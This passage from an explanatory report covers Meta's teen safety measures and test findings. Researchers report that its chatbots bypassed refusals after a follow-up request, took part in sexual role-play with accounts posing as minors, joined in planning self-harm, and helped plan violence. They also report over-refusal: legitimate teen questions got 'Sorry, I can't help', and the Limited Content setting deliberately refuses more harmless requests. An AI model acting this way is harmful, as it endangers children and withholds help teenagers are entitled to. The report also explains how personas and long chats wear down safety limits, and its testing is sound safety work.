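The settlement could go further than the New Mexico decree because Meta agreed to it voluntarily, which makes such measures allowable, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. IAPP also calls the accuracy benchmarks stringent. The states also released their child-privacy claims over the data that Meta needs for its under-13 model, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. That removed part of the legal risk that had constrained Biedscheid, at least for the states that signed.

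Meta must test its methods every year, and an independent auditor will check its compliance. Tech Policy Press reports that the auditor would have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. These tests and audits are the most promising source of real accuracy figures so far, provided the results become public.

### Privacy, mistaken adults and missed teenagers

To find teenagers among users presumed to be adults, Meta must examine the adults too, and EFF objects to this. It argues that age checks threaten everyone's anonymity and privacy, while the settlement gives adults neither better privacy nor more control over their accounts in return. Sensitive data can also leak. EFF is particularly critical of the requirement to keep monitoring adult accounts for signs of evasion, which it regards as ten years of compulsory surveillance.

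The settlement requires Meta to queue information collected only for age assurance for deletion once it has determined the user's age. Meta may keep some technical records to detect cheating, but must delete them within 90 days of no longer needing them. EFF objects that the main deletion only has to happen within a "reasonable" period, which the agreement never defines. Meta can also keep the result, so it could have a record for years that it classified somebody as a teenager.

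The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is less hostile than some other privacy groups and supports age assurance if it comes with strong privacy rules. It welcomed the settlement's limits on data, yearly independent audits and requirement that the systems work across different demographic groups, but cautioned that much depends on how Meta carries them out.

One advantage of age prediction over universal ID checks is that it mostly uses likes, friendships and login times that Meta has already collected. Those who have to share more are mainly people the software flags. They may have to submit a document or a video of their face to get their adult account back, which makes false flags a privacy problem as well as a nuisance.

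EFF's strongest point is about those false flags. The settlement limits how many minors Meta may mistake for adults, but not how many adults it may mistake for minors. In the invented example, the low threshold would satisfy every limit while restricting 76,000 adults. Meta has commercial reasons not to go that far, since adults with restricted accounts will complain or leave. The only protection the agreement gives them is a right to appeal. Meta must make the appeal easy to find, decide it in a timely manner, and give a reason for the decision.

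Other critics worry about the teenagers Meta fails to identify. Titania Jordan of Bark Technologies, which sells online-safety products for families, told Good Morning America that Teen Account restrictions "do nothing" for children who entered a fake age. She also mentioned secret second accounts. Age prediction is meant to catch children who entered a fake age, so her criticism is too broad where the software works. Second accounts are harder to detect because a new account has little history to analyse and may have few of the friends who would reveal that its owner is a teenager. The fourteen-day rule should help with some of these accounts, but it covers only the participating states.

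### Whether app stores should check instead

Meta would prefer that app stores, chiefly Apple's and Google's, verify each user's age and pass the information on to apps, and it wants laws that require them to do so. Mark Zuckerberg testified in February 2026 that verification would be more effective if device makers handled it. Texas already has a similar law, which requires people under 18 to get a parent's consent before they download an age-restricted app.

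There is a decent case for having app stores verify age. A family would prove a child's age once rather than separately to dozens of apps, and fewer companies would handle identity documents. A teenager who gave Instagram a false birthday would also have to deceive the app store. Meta says that 88% of American parents support the approach. In *Meta's Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, Meta (2026) argues that teenagers will be protected consistently across the many apps they use only if app stores supply verified ages.

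This position also suits Meta, which would no longer bear most of the cost, or the blame when a check fails. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Tech Policy Press that the company was trying to move the whole industry to strict age verification and that "it might work."

Google disputes that the plan is as simple as its backers suggest. In a blog post quoted by Ortutay, it objected that app-store checks don't cover desktop computers or shared family devices, and may not work for preinstalled apps. These gaps matter for AI characters because Meta also offered them on the web, where a teenager using the family laptop would not go through an app store.

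The two approaches can work together, and the settlement already requires Meta to take account of age signals from Apple's and Google's systems. These signals would be most useful for new accounts, which have too little history for Meta to learn much from behaviour. But if a child borrowed a parent's phone, the signal would indicate an adult, so Meta would still need its own software to detect the child.

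## The parental controls and topic limits promised for the new characters

Once Meta has identified a user as a teenager, its default limits apply without anyone in the family doing anything. The controls that Mosseri and Wang announced on 17 October 2025 also need a parent, because they work only through supervision. The two executives promised parents:

- a switch to turn off a teenager's one-on-one chats with all AI characters
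- a way to block individual characters and leave the others available
- a list of the topics the teenager was discussing with characters and with the Meta AI assistant.

Parents were due to start seeing these tools early in 2026. In its January notice, Meta said the controls, once delivered, would apply to the rebuilt characters, and that it was still working on showing parents what teenagers discussed with the assistant. By December 2026, there was evidence only of the feature for the assistant.

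| Promise of October 2025 | Status by December 2026 | Where and for whom |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off all character chats | No evidence of release | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Block individual characters | No evidence of release | Nobody, as far as is known |
| See topics discussed with characters | No evidence of release | Nobody, as far as is known |
| See topics discussed with the assistant | Released in April 2026 | Supervising parents in five countries at first, then more widely |

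Meta also delivered some tools that were not in the October plan, including alerts about suicide and self-harm. These concern the assistant too. Parents still can't turn the assistant off. Meta's help page on supervision lists the controls for each app, and none of them does this.

### Whether the new characters came out

There is no sign that Meta has released the rebuilt characters to teenagers. The latest dated evidence is from early October 2026, when Meta extended supervision to its separate Meta AI app. Hutchinson's report on that launch describes controls for the assistant only. The help page on supervision covers the Meta AI app, so it probably dates from October or later, and it lists no option for parents to turn off or block characters. According to the page, parents can see which AIs a teenager has chatted with on Messenger, but that statement could refer to the assistant or be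 left over from before the pause.

Meta missed its early 2026 target for the character controls. It never gave a release date for the characters themselves, so it has not clearly delayed them again.

It is unclear whether Meta has dropped the idea. In January the company said it was not abandoning its efforts and wanted to develop a special version for teenagers, according to Diallo. In August it stopped everyone, including adults, from creating or editing characters in AI Studio. That is consistent with either a rebuild or a gradual retreat from the product.

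Meanwhile, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) states that it is only for people aged 18 and over. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* reports that it was available only in the United States at launch and helps with schedules, shopping and long-term goals. A teenager whom Meta mistakes for an adult might still get in, unless Meta checks ages more strictly for Muse than for its other products.

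### How topic insights work

Topic insights show a supervising parent what a teenager asks the assistant about. Meta's software sorts each question into one of 16 broad topics, which then appears in the Insights tab. According to Meta's help page, a request for the plot of the second *Dune* film appears as "Entertainment", and a question about easy after-school snacks appears as "Lifestyle". The parent cannot see the teenager's messages or the assistant's replies.

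The feature began in the United States, the UK, Australia, Canada and Brazil. Meta said in April that supervising parents in the rest of the world would get it "in the coming weeks". It reached Japan in October, almost six months later, according to CoRRiENTE's *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology news site.

It's also uncertain whether the feature works on Facebook. Meta's April announcement included Facebook, but the help page on supervision lists topic insights only for Instagram, Messenger and the Meta AI app. As Meta described the feature in April, parents see only what a teenager asked in the app they are checking, so a parent who checks only Instagram would miss a conversation on Messenger.

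The broad labels can hide a serious question or make a harmless one look worrying. A question about shin splints and a question about how to stop taking pills would both appear under "Health and Well-being". A parent who sees "Relationships" can't tell whether a teenager wanted advice about a friend or was treating the assistant as a girlfriend.

The list can also be incomplete. Meta does not categorise messages that are very short or lack context, and gives "hey, whatsup?" as an example. Someone who uses the assistant for company may send many messages like that, so the list may show homework questions more reliably than the kind of attachment that made people worry about AI characters. It also shows at most ten topics, so it will leave some out if a teenager raises more than ten in a week.

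Meta presents the feature mainly as a way to start a conversation. It worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center on eleven questions for parents, including whether their teenager has ever asked AI something because it felt easier than asking a person. The accompanying advice is to look at the list together. Broad labels are reasonable for that purpose, and they give some privacy to a teenager asking about their sexuality, for example, but they are much less useful for spotting a teenager in trouble.

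### How the suicide and self-harm alerts work

Meta introduced new alerts for parents in July 2026. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* describes a dedicated AI system that looks for conversations in which a teenager may be at risk. A clear reference to self-harm can trigger an alert even if the teenager words it subtly. Instagram's older alerts depend instead on a teenager repeatedly searching for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time.

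When the software flags a conversation, a person checks it before Meta contacts the parent. The parent then gets a notification and expert advice on talking to their child. Meta does not say that the parent can read the conversation, and the general rule in Meta's *Support your teen with supervision* is that parents can't see message content. The teenager still loses some privacy, because a reviewer may read what they wrote.

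If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent, accepting that some parents will get a distressing message without real cause. That's probably the right choice, since a false alarm usually leads to an awkward conversation, while a missed warning could lead to a death. But after repeated false alarms, parents may stop taking the alerts seriously and teenagers may stop confiding in anyone.

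But this caution applies only to conversations the software has flagged. The reviewers can dismiss false alarms, but they never see the conversations the software misses, and Meta's announcement gives no estimate of how many there are.

Common Sense Media found this kind of failure in Meta's earlier systems in 2025, when testers using teenage accounts could explicitly disclose active self-harm without getting any crisis resources. Meta built the new system later, so those results can't show how well it works. A similar test of the new system would be useful, but nobody outside Meta appears to have published one.

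Common Sense Media also found that Meta AI often answered requests for support with "Sorry, I can't help". Meta has since asked more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenage mental health to review responses to hundreds of prompts. It says it is using their feedback to make the assistant acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly. This may also make the alerts more effective, because a teenager who gets a refusal may stop writing before the software has much to detect.

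The human check takes time, and Meta has not said how quickly it will notify parents. In July, it was still building a system to contact emergency services in the most urgent cases, which would also cover adults. Meta already alerts emergency services to some posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made over 19,000 such referrals in 2025.

Meta first offered the alerts to parents who use Instagram supervision in the United States, the UK, Australia and Canada. ABC News reported that Meta planned to extend them worldwide by the end of 2026. In early October, CoRRiENTE still described them as a feature in development, so parents in Japan apparently did not have them yet.

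### Supervision in the separate Meta AI app

Until October 2026, a teenager could avoid topic insights by talking to the assistant in the Meta AI app instead of on Instagram. Meta closed this gap on 5 October, when it began extending supervision to the app. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the expansion as global.

Once a parent and teenager have linked their accounts, the parent sees the same kind of topic list but still can't read the conversations. The parent can also choose Limited Content, which makes the assistant decline a wider range of requests. The teenager gets a notification and can ask to change back, but the parent must approve. Meta says supervision also covers conversations with Meta AI through its smart glasses, but not music, calls or photos.

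In July 2026, Meta extended Limited Content, an Instagram setting since October 2025, to conversations with the assistant when parents chose it through Instagram. The setting deliberately makes the assistant more likely to refuse harmless requests. Common Sense Media's 2025 tests suggest this could be a drawback, because the assistant already refused legitimate questions about friendships and growing up while still answering dangerous ones. Meta has not specified which additional requests the assistant declines under the setting.

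The new supervision has other gaps. Meta's help page lists time limits for Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads, but not for the Meta AI app. If the list is complete, a teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can open the Meta AI app and keep talking to the same assistant. The page doesn't list self-harm alerts for the app either, so it's unclear whether a conversation there can trigger one.

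| Tool | What triggers it | What the parent sees | What stays private from the parent | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic insights | A question that the software can categorise | Up to ten broad topics from the past week | Messages and replies | Labels too broad; short messages left out |
| Self-harm alerts | A flagged conversation that a reviewer has checked | A warning and expert advice | The conversation, it seems | False alarms when intent is unclear; unknown number of misses |
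| Supervision in the Meta AI app | A parent and teenager link accounts | Broad topics and the content setting | Messages and replies | Limited Content may refuse harmless requests |

### What the AI may discuss with teenagers

The topic limits apply whether or not a parent has enrolled. Diallo reported in January that the new characters would stick to the kinds of topics allowed before the pause, such as education, sport and hobbies.

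That limit could mean that Meta will offer only characters made for approved subjects, or that every character will refuse to talk about anything else. The October wording describes the first approach. Under that approach, a football character might still respond when a teenager brings up a break-up, provided the conversation stays off barred topics. The second approach would be safer but more frustrating to use. For example, a teenager who told the football character about being bullied in the changing room would get no help. Meta has not explained which approach the new characters will take.

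The assistant has to answer questions on almost anything, so Meta limits it by listing what it should avoid. The list includes sexual and romantic conversations and recipes for alcoholic drinks.

Meta's descriptions of how its AI handles suicide, self-harm and eating disorders don't quite agree. According to the topic insights help page, the assistant "will not engage" on suicide or eating disorders. Mosseri and Wang wrote that the characters were designed to avoid only age-inappropriate discussions of these subjects and conversations that encourage or enable them. In Meta's July announcement, the assistant acknowledges a distressed teenager's feelings before referring them to help. The July approach is better for the teenager but harder to build, because the software has to distinguish a request for support from a request for a method.

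The 13+ content setting is the general standard behind these rules. Meta has not published a score for how often the assistant meets it.

The setting also reached countries at different times. It began in English in the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia in October 2025. A year later, CoRRiENTE reported that the film-inspired design had not yet reached Japan, although parents there could already switch from a default called 13+ to Limited Content. It isn't clear what 13+ meant in Japan before the new design arrived.

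### The dispute over PG-13

Meta at first used the film industry's PG-13 label. This gave parents a familiar comparison, but it could also suggest that the people who rate films had approved Meta's system. The Motion Picture Association objected to Meta's use of the label before the two reached an agreement.

On 16 April 2026 Meta revised the October post, which now describes the AI's responses as "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+ and parent feedback". In a note, Meta says it drew on the association's public guidelines but acknowledges that its moderation systems differ from a ratings board, so "the experience may not be exactly the same." On 7 May it added the same explanation to its April post about topic insights.

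The agreement gave parents a more accurate description of what was apparently the same system, as Meta announced no change to the AI itself. In the multistate settlement in August, which used the new wording, Meta committed to keeping teenagers in the 13+ setting by default.

### How many families use supervision

The topic limits cover every user Meta has identified as a teenager, but only families that enrol in supervision get the insights and alerts. Both the parent and the teenager must agree to supervision, and either can end it at any time, in which case the other is notified. Only one parent can supervise a teenager, so separated parents have to decide which of them will do it. A parent can manage several apps from one profile, but one who uses none of Meta's apps would first have to join one.

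These rules respect teenagers' independence, but they probably also affect which families take part. A teenager who is hiding an eating disorder or is afraid of a parent has much more reason to refuse than one who gets on well with their parents, and may be among those who most need someone to notice.

Meta claims that American enrolment more than doubled in a year, but without a starting number, the share of teenagers covered is unclear. It could have risen from 2% to just over 4%, or from 20% to just over 40%. The figure also covers supervision in general, including families who only wanted a time limit, so it doesn't show how many parents ever opened the Insights tab. Nobody outside Meta appears to have measured use of the AI tools.

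The reach of the alerts depends heavily on enrolment. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of teenagers are enrolled in parental supervision and Meta's software catches 80% of conversations that suggest a risk of suicide. If enrolled teenagers are as likely as others to have such conversations, parents would be alerted to only 8% of them. Perfect software would raise that to 10%, while doubling enrolment would raise it to 16%, so Meta could achieve more by enrolling families than by perfecting the software.

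Meta agreed in the settlement to encourage parents to set up supervision. It must also tell supervising parents more, such as when a teenager links a second account. The settlement's new time limits, however, will apply by default to teenagers in the participating states.

### Whether the tools shift the burden to parents

According to Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking*, the children's advocacy group Fairplay argues that topic insights make parents responsible for safety when the platform should be. Jay Bonggolto, who wrote the article, agrees that Meta is shifting its moral responsibility to parents, but he appreciates being able to see whether a child is using the assistant for homework or "getting lost in odd topics".

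Meta argues that parents want to know how their children use AI and that the tools make this easier. It also notes that the tools add to protections that apply automatically. Larry Magid, who heads the online-safety nonprofit ConnectSafely, supports the self-harm alerts. He believes that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their child may be in danger, and he thinks Meta has balanced the two well. He isn't impartial, since he advocated for the alerts and Meta publishes a ConnectSafely guide for families on its site. His argument is still good, because parents can help a suicidal child in ways that a company can't.

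Even Common Sense Media, one of Meta's harshest critics, wants parents to have more control and cites research finding that active parental involvement is strongly protective. But it also wanted Meta to withdraw the assistant from teenagers until the company had rebuilt the safety systems. On this view, parental controls are useful but a poor substitute for a safe product.

Fairplay's criticism applies more to topic insights than to the alerts. To use topic insights, a parent has to remember to look every week, interpret a vague label and raise the subject tactfully, whereas for the alerts Meta does the monitoring and contacts the parent only when something seems wrong.

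The criticism would matter more if the characters came back. If Meta releases the new ones on the terms of the October plan, teenagers whose parents never enrolled will have access to them by default, and their safety will depend entirely on how well Meta has built the characters.

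## Reports of harmful chats with minors and Meta's internal rules

Most of the public evidence on how Meta's chatbots treated teenagers before the pause comes from adults who posed as teenagers in conversations with the chatbots. Newspaper reporters did this in early 2025, and Common Sense Media did it that summer. In August 2025, Reuters also reported on Meta's internal rules for what its chatbots could say to children. All three investigations covered the Meta AI assistant as well as the AI characters, and many of their findings therefore apply to the assistant, which teenagers could still use during the pause.

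### Hundreds of test conversations

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) grew out of concerns among staff in several Meta departments. According to people who had worked on the company's AI characters, these staff feared that Meta was making the characters capable of sexual conversation without protecting minors from it. From January 2025, the newspaper's reporters held hundreds of conversations with Meta's assistant and with user-made characters. In some tests they used Instagram accounts with a registered age of 13, and in others they posed as adults.

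When the reporters posed as minors, the assistant and many of the characters took part in sexual role-play and sometimes escalated it. The assistant did so even when a tester began by giving an age and school grade, and it routinely worked the tester's age into the story. The assistant often refused a request or steered the tester towards something innocent, such as building a snowman, but a simple follow-up request regularly got past this.

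The assistant behaved no better when it used a licensed celebrity voice. According to the paper's sources, Meta had paid celebrities up to seven figures for their voices and had assured them that it would keep the voices out of sexual conversations. Some of the role-play involved Disney film characters, and Disney demanded that Meta stop it.

The reporters then looked at user-made characters that Meta had approved and was recommending as popular. The vast majority would take part in sexual scenarios with adults. Some posed as minors, and some steered the conversation towards sex themselves. In February the paper sent Meta transcripts of chats with one of these characters, a sexualised schoolgirl, which was still available two months later.

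Meta made several changes after seeing the findings. It created a separate version of the assistant for accounts registered to teenagers. This version still allowed some romance but refused explicit role-play. Some user-made characters that had presented themselves as children began to describe themselves as "ageless", though they sometimes contradicted this later in the conversation. In tests shortly before publication, the assistant still often allowed romantic role-play when a user claimed to be underage.

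### Meta's objection, and the 0.02% figure

A Meta spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the newspaper's use of the product was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and referred to people who "want to spend hours manipulating our products". Meta said sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*.

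As Meta said, the tests can't show how often this happened to real teenagers, because the reporters chose their messages to find failures. But Meta's word "hypothetical" is hard to defend. One Meta employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even if the user claimed to be 13, which suggests that hours of manipulation weren't needed. People familiar with the work also told the paper that users mostly wanted companionship from the characters, often with romantic overtones, despite Meta's efforts to interest them in holiday planning and history homework.

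Meta has since used a similar method. Hundreds of its contractors created dummy under-18 accounts and sent prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI to see how they handled suicide, drugs and sex, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. The project was still active in April 2026, and Meta calls it routine safety work. This makes it awkward for Meta to object to testers who pose as teenagers, although it also complained about how hard the reporters had pushed.

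The 0.02% figure, or one response in 5,000, is more informative than the spokesman's remark, but it doesn't show how the sexual responses were distributed among teenagers. Suppose 100,000 teenagers each received 500 responses in a month, or 50 million altogether. About 10,000 of those responses would be sexual. They could have gone to 10,000 different teenagers, or they could have come in 200 long role-plays with 50 sexual responses each, and each of those conversations would be much more serious than a single sexual response.

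Nobody outside Meta can replace the invented numbers with real ones. *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users* reported that Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway declined in August 2025 to comment on how many of the company's chatbot users were minors. The percentage also depends on which responses Meta recognised as sexual and which users it recognised as under 18.

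### The internal content standards

The test conversations did not show whether the chatbots were breaking or following Meta's rules. On 14 August 2025, Reuters published its review of an internal Meta document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which allowed the chatbots to have some romantic conversations with children.

The document was more than 200 pages long, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters article. It covered Meta's assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, and defined what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's generative AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that it was authentic.

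The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child. They also allowed comments on a child's attractiveness, and one example marked as acceptable involved an eight-year-old. They barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. As Reuters quoted it, that limit applied only to children too young to have an Instagram or Facebook account.

The document described which replies Meta would tolerate, and noted that they might not be "ideal or even preferable". But the limit of what is acceptable matters in training. If the people who label replies for Meta's safety-scoring program mark a flirtatious reply to a child as acceptable because the standards allow it, the program learns to let similar replies through. A more accurate program wouldn't fix this, since it would be applying the rule correctly.

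After Reuters sent questions in early August, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualises children, but acknowledged that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about, and it declined to provide the updated document.

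The whole permission seems unlikely to have been a mistake, though a single bad example could slip into a document of this length. Three departments had approved the text, and The Wall Street Journal had already reported a deliberate decision to loosen the rules on romance. In 2023, a competition at Defcon, a hackers' conference, found Meta's chatbot much less likely to misbehave than its rivals, but also more boring. Product managers told staff that Zuckerberg thought the team was being too cautious, and Meta then exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that the exemption would expose minors to sexual role-play. Meta denies that Zuckerberg resisted adding safeguards.

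The exemption concerned romantic role-play in general, so it doesn't explain why anyone wrote an example about an eight-year-old. It suggests that by the time Meta's staff were training these chatbots, the company wanted to offer romance and had to keep it away from children.

Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling content is different from a company producing it itself. She considers the moral difference clear but the legal consequences unsettled. If Meta's chatbot sends a child sexual messages, the company's own product has written them, rather than a stranger on Instagram whom Meta failed to stop.

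The report led to a Senate investigation under Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and a letter from 44 state attorneys general to AI companies.

### Common Sense Media's tests

Two weeks after the Reuters report, Common Sense Media published a risk assessment of Meta AI that focused more on what happened when a teenager was in trouble than on romance. Its testers used accounts with teenage ages on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the separate Meta AI app. They worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, which studies mental health and technology, and tested subjects including self-harm, eating disorders, drugs, sex and hate speech. The organisation's *Risk Assessments* page describes its general method as a mix of single prompts and longer exchanges that imitate how young people use AI.

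Robbie Torney, who runs the organisation's AI programmes, gave evidence to a Senate subcommittee in September. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), he reported that only about one conversation in five led to an appropriate crisis response, even when the prompts clearly contained self-harm or suicide content. In some of the others, the chatbot joined in planning the harm.

Torney didn't say how many conversations that rate was based on, so its precision is unclear. If 4 of 20 conversations went well, the usual margin of error would put the rate between about 8% and 42%. If 40 of 200 did, the range would be about 15% to 26%. These ranges assume a random sample, but the testers wrote the conversations themselves. Even 42% would be a poor result for messages that stated the danger openly.

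The assessment also describes one tester's exported list of the details Meta AI had stored about her. The list contained many entries about hunger and weight loss, but left out that she loved her sister and liked history class.

Common Sense Media found Meta's filters for sexual content much better after the company's fixes, though they still didn't block all explicit role-play. In one test, the chatbot failed to respond properly when a tester posing as a fourteen-year-old described abuse by a teacher. The assessment attributed such failures to the absence of the explicit words that usually trigger the filters. Meta AI did better on sexual orientation and gender identity, where its replies were sometimes supportive.

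Common Sense Media rated Meta AI an unacceptable risk for teenagers, both as an assistant and as a companion. It says its ratings combine the likelihood and severity of harm, so a product can get a bad rating for serious failures that few users encounter.

This evidence calls for some caution because Common Sense Media campaigns on the issue and released the results alongside a petition against Meta's companions. It also receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), and both funders have an interest in how Meta's AI compares with its competitors. Common Sense Media says its funders have no role in testing or scoring, and it has also published critical findings about ChatGPT and Claude. Torney told the senators that The Washington Post had reviewed the Meta tests and independently corroborated many of them.

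*Meta AI on Instagram Reportedly Facilitated Suicide and Eating Disorder Roleplay*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, notes that the evidence comes from structured testing and not from confirmed harm to an identified user. The testing establishes only that the product would respond in this way to a teenager's account.

Common Sense Media sent Meta its findings two business days before publication, which left the company little time to respond. Torney complained that only Meta's crisis communications staff got in touch, whereas at other companies the product safety team usually does. According to Torney, Meta has repeatedly said it has fixed the problems.

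### Which failures belonged to the assistant

Pausing the characters did not fully remove the problem, even for teenagers Meta could identify, because the assistant had also produced harmful chats. It took part in sexual role-play in the newspaper's tests, and Meta's internal standards also covered it. Common Sense Media's unacceptable rating applied to the assistant as well.

Some behaviour does seem more typical of the characters. The false claims to be real people came from Meta's AI companions, which also sent teenage accounts sexualised pictures of themselves, according to Common Sense Media. The user-made characters in the newspaper's tests were also more likely to have a sexual persona already written, so a teenager wouldn't have to ask for one.

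The one-in-five result can't be attributed specifically to the assistant or the characters, because Torney did not separate their conversations. For a teenager in a crisis, though, the assistant's failures arguably matter more, because it appears throughout Meta's apps and looks like the sensible place to ask for help.

### The failure rates presented in New Mexico

Meta's own tests became public in February 2026, during the jury trial of New Mexico's lawsuit. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness for the state, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports that Meta had not released the tested product.

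So the 67% isn't a failure rate for the assistant or for the characters that teenagers were using. It was the highest of the results, as "up to" indicates, rather than an average. It can't be compared with Meta's 0.02% because companies test safety mainly with prompts meant to provoke bad replies, while the 0.02% covered everything under-18s received in a month, including answers about homework and football, so the same chatbot could have both rates.

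Withholding a product that fails testing is the right decision, and it is a good defence against the claim that Meta exposed teenagers to a chatbot with a 67% failure rate. It is less reassuring about Meta's methods, because a team that already knew how to keep a chatbot within the rules would presumably not have built one that broke them so often. Running the same tests on the released assistant would be far more informative.

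In his August judgment, Judge Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that users were interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualised way. He relied on Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who had testified at trial in May about how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots for this purpose and about the dangers to users under 18.

### How a chatbot comes to write such replies

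If a character's instructions describe a flirtatious teenager, a flirtatious reply fits them better than a refusal does, so the model's safety training has to counteract the persona. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore make unsafe replies more likely without mentioning sex.

Personal details can make the role-play more convincing. One user-made character in The Wall Street Journal's tests claimed to be a high-school student from Oakland, California, where the reporter lived. It then proposed meeting at a real café within six blocks of him. A lonely teenager could have been persuaded to go.

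Long conversations create a different problem. Torney told the senators that as a chat grows, its history pushes the safety instructions out of the model's working memory, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. A developer can prevent this by resending the instructions with every message, but they would still be a few paragraphs alongside hours of role-play, and the model may give more weight to the role-play.

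Longer chats would be riskier even if the limits never weakened. Suppose that each risky message has a 2% chance of producing an unacceptable reply, independently of the others. After 50 such messages, the chance of at least one unacceptable reply is about 64%. A company that tests single messages would therefore measure a failure rate of only 2%, even though a teenager who talks to the product every evening would probably get an unacceptable reply at some point.

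A rule that allows some romance is harder to enforce than one that bans it from the start. After Meta's first changes in 2025, the version of the assistant for teenagers could begin a romantic scene but had to stop before it became explicit. The software therefore had to detect the right moment to stop in a story that had been heading that way for some time. Filters for particular words don't help much, because a scene can become inappropriate well before those words appear.

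Poor information about age explains only part of the early evidence, because the assistant engaged in sexual role-play even with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The separate teenage version was meant to correct this, but age detection then became the weak point. The paper's last tests suggest that Meta's assistant often didn't act on statements such as "I'm 14," which a human moderator would heed whatever the account's birthday.

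### The interim changes of August and September 2025

On 29 August 2025, the day after Common Sense Media published its assessment, news broke that Meta was retraining its chatbots to stop engaging with teenagers on suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance, and to direct them to expert resources instead. Otway described the measures as interim.

Stone had treated the passages on romance as errors that contradicted Meta's policies. Two weeks later, Otway acknowledged that the chatbots had been able to discuss all four subjects with teenagers in ways that Meta had considered appropriate, and that this was a mistake, according to *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*. Her account is more candid than Stone's and fits better with the departments' approval of the standards.

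In September, Business Insider obtained the revised guidelines that contractors were using to train the chatbots. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* summarises the new limits, which bar romantic role-play with minors and with adults who ask the chatbot to play a minor. Chatbots may still discuss subjects such as abuse, as long as they don't enable or encourage it. This exception is sensible because a child who has been abused may try to tell a chatbot before telling a person.

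| Subject | Before the changes | Under the interim rules |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic role-play with a minor | Allowed within limits | Barred |
| Romantic role-play in which the chatbot plays a minor | Allowed for adults if the character described itself as high-school aged | Barred |
| Suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, with teenagers | Allowed where Meta considered the reply appropriate | No engagement; referral to expert resources |
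| AI characters open to teenagers | A wider selection | Characters that promote education and creativity |

It isn't clear how much the August limit on characters changed. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Zuckerberg approved a ban on user-made characters for registered teenage accounts in late 2024, and Instagram was blocking AI Studio for such accounts by the end of April 2025. If the ban had worked, teenagers should already have lost access to the sexualised user-made characters that Meta promised in August to keep from them. Either the ban left some characters available or the August announcement partly repeated it.

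The earliest evidence on the retraining comes from Torney, who testified that his colleagues could still get harmful replies from Meta AI on 12 September, two weeks after the announcement. His example was about disordered eating, a subject the chatbots were supposed to avoid. Meta had described the updates as "already in progress", so his colleagues may have tested the system before the work was finished.

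A more thorough test followed in November. For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), its researchers and Stanford psychiatrists tested Meta AI, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 13 mental health conditions. They used teenage accounts for all but Claude, which is only for adults. Some tests consisted of one clear statement and a reply. In others, the symptoms emerged gradually over a long conversation, which the psychiatrists considered closer to how teenagers talk.

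Common Sense Media reported that the four chatbots, taken together, had become significantly better at responding to explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm. They did much worse in long conversations, where they missed warning signs, got distracted by side issues, and applied their safety limits less strictly as the chat went on. Common Sense Media rated the overall risk unacceptable. Because it didn't report the improvement separately for each product, it's uncertain how much Meta's chatbot improved or how much Meta's August retraining contributed.

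One would expect this pattern if a company trained its chatbot to recognise certain subjects. An explicit statement is easy to match to a list of barred subjects, but a teenager who mentions skipping lunch, then says they feel cold, then asks about exercise has never raised one.

The November tests concerned mental health, so they don't show whether the chatbots followed the ban on romance. The interim rules also didn't deal with every danger. In a 2026 study of how chatbots respond to people planning violence, Meta AI assisted in 97% of its responses, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Only Perplexity assisted more often, at 100%. Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem.

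## Why Meta acted when it did, and how the press read it

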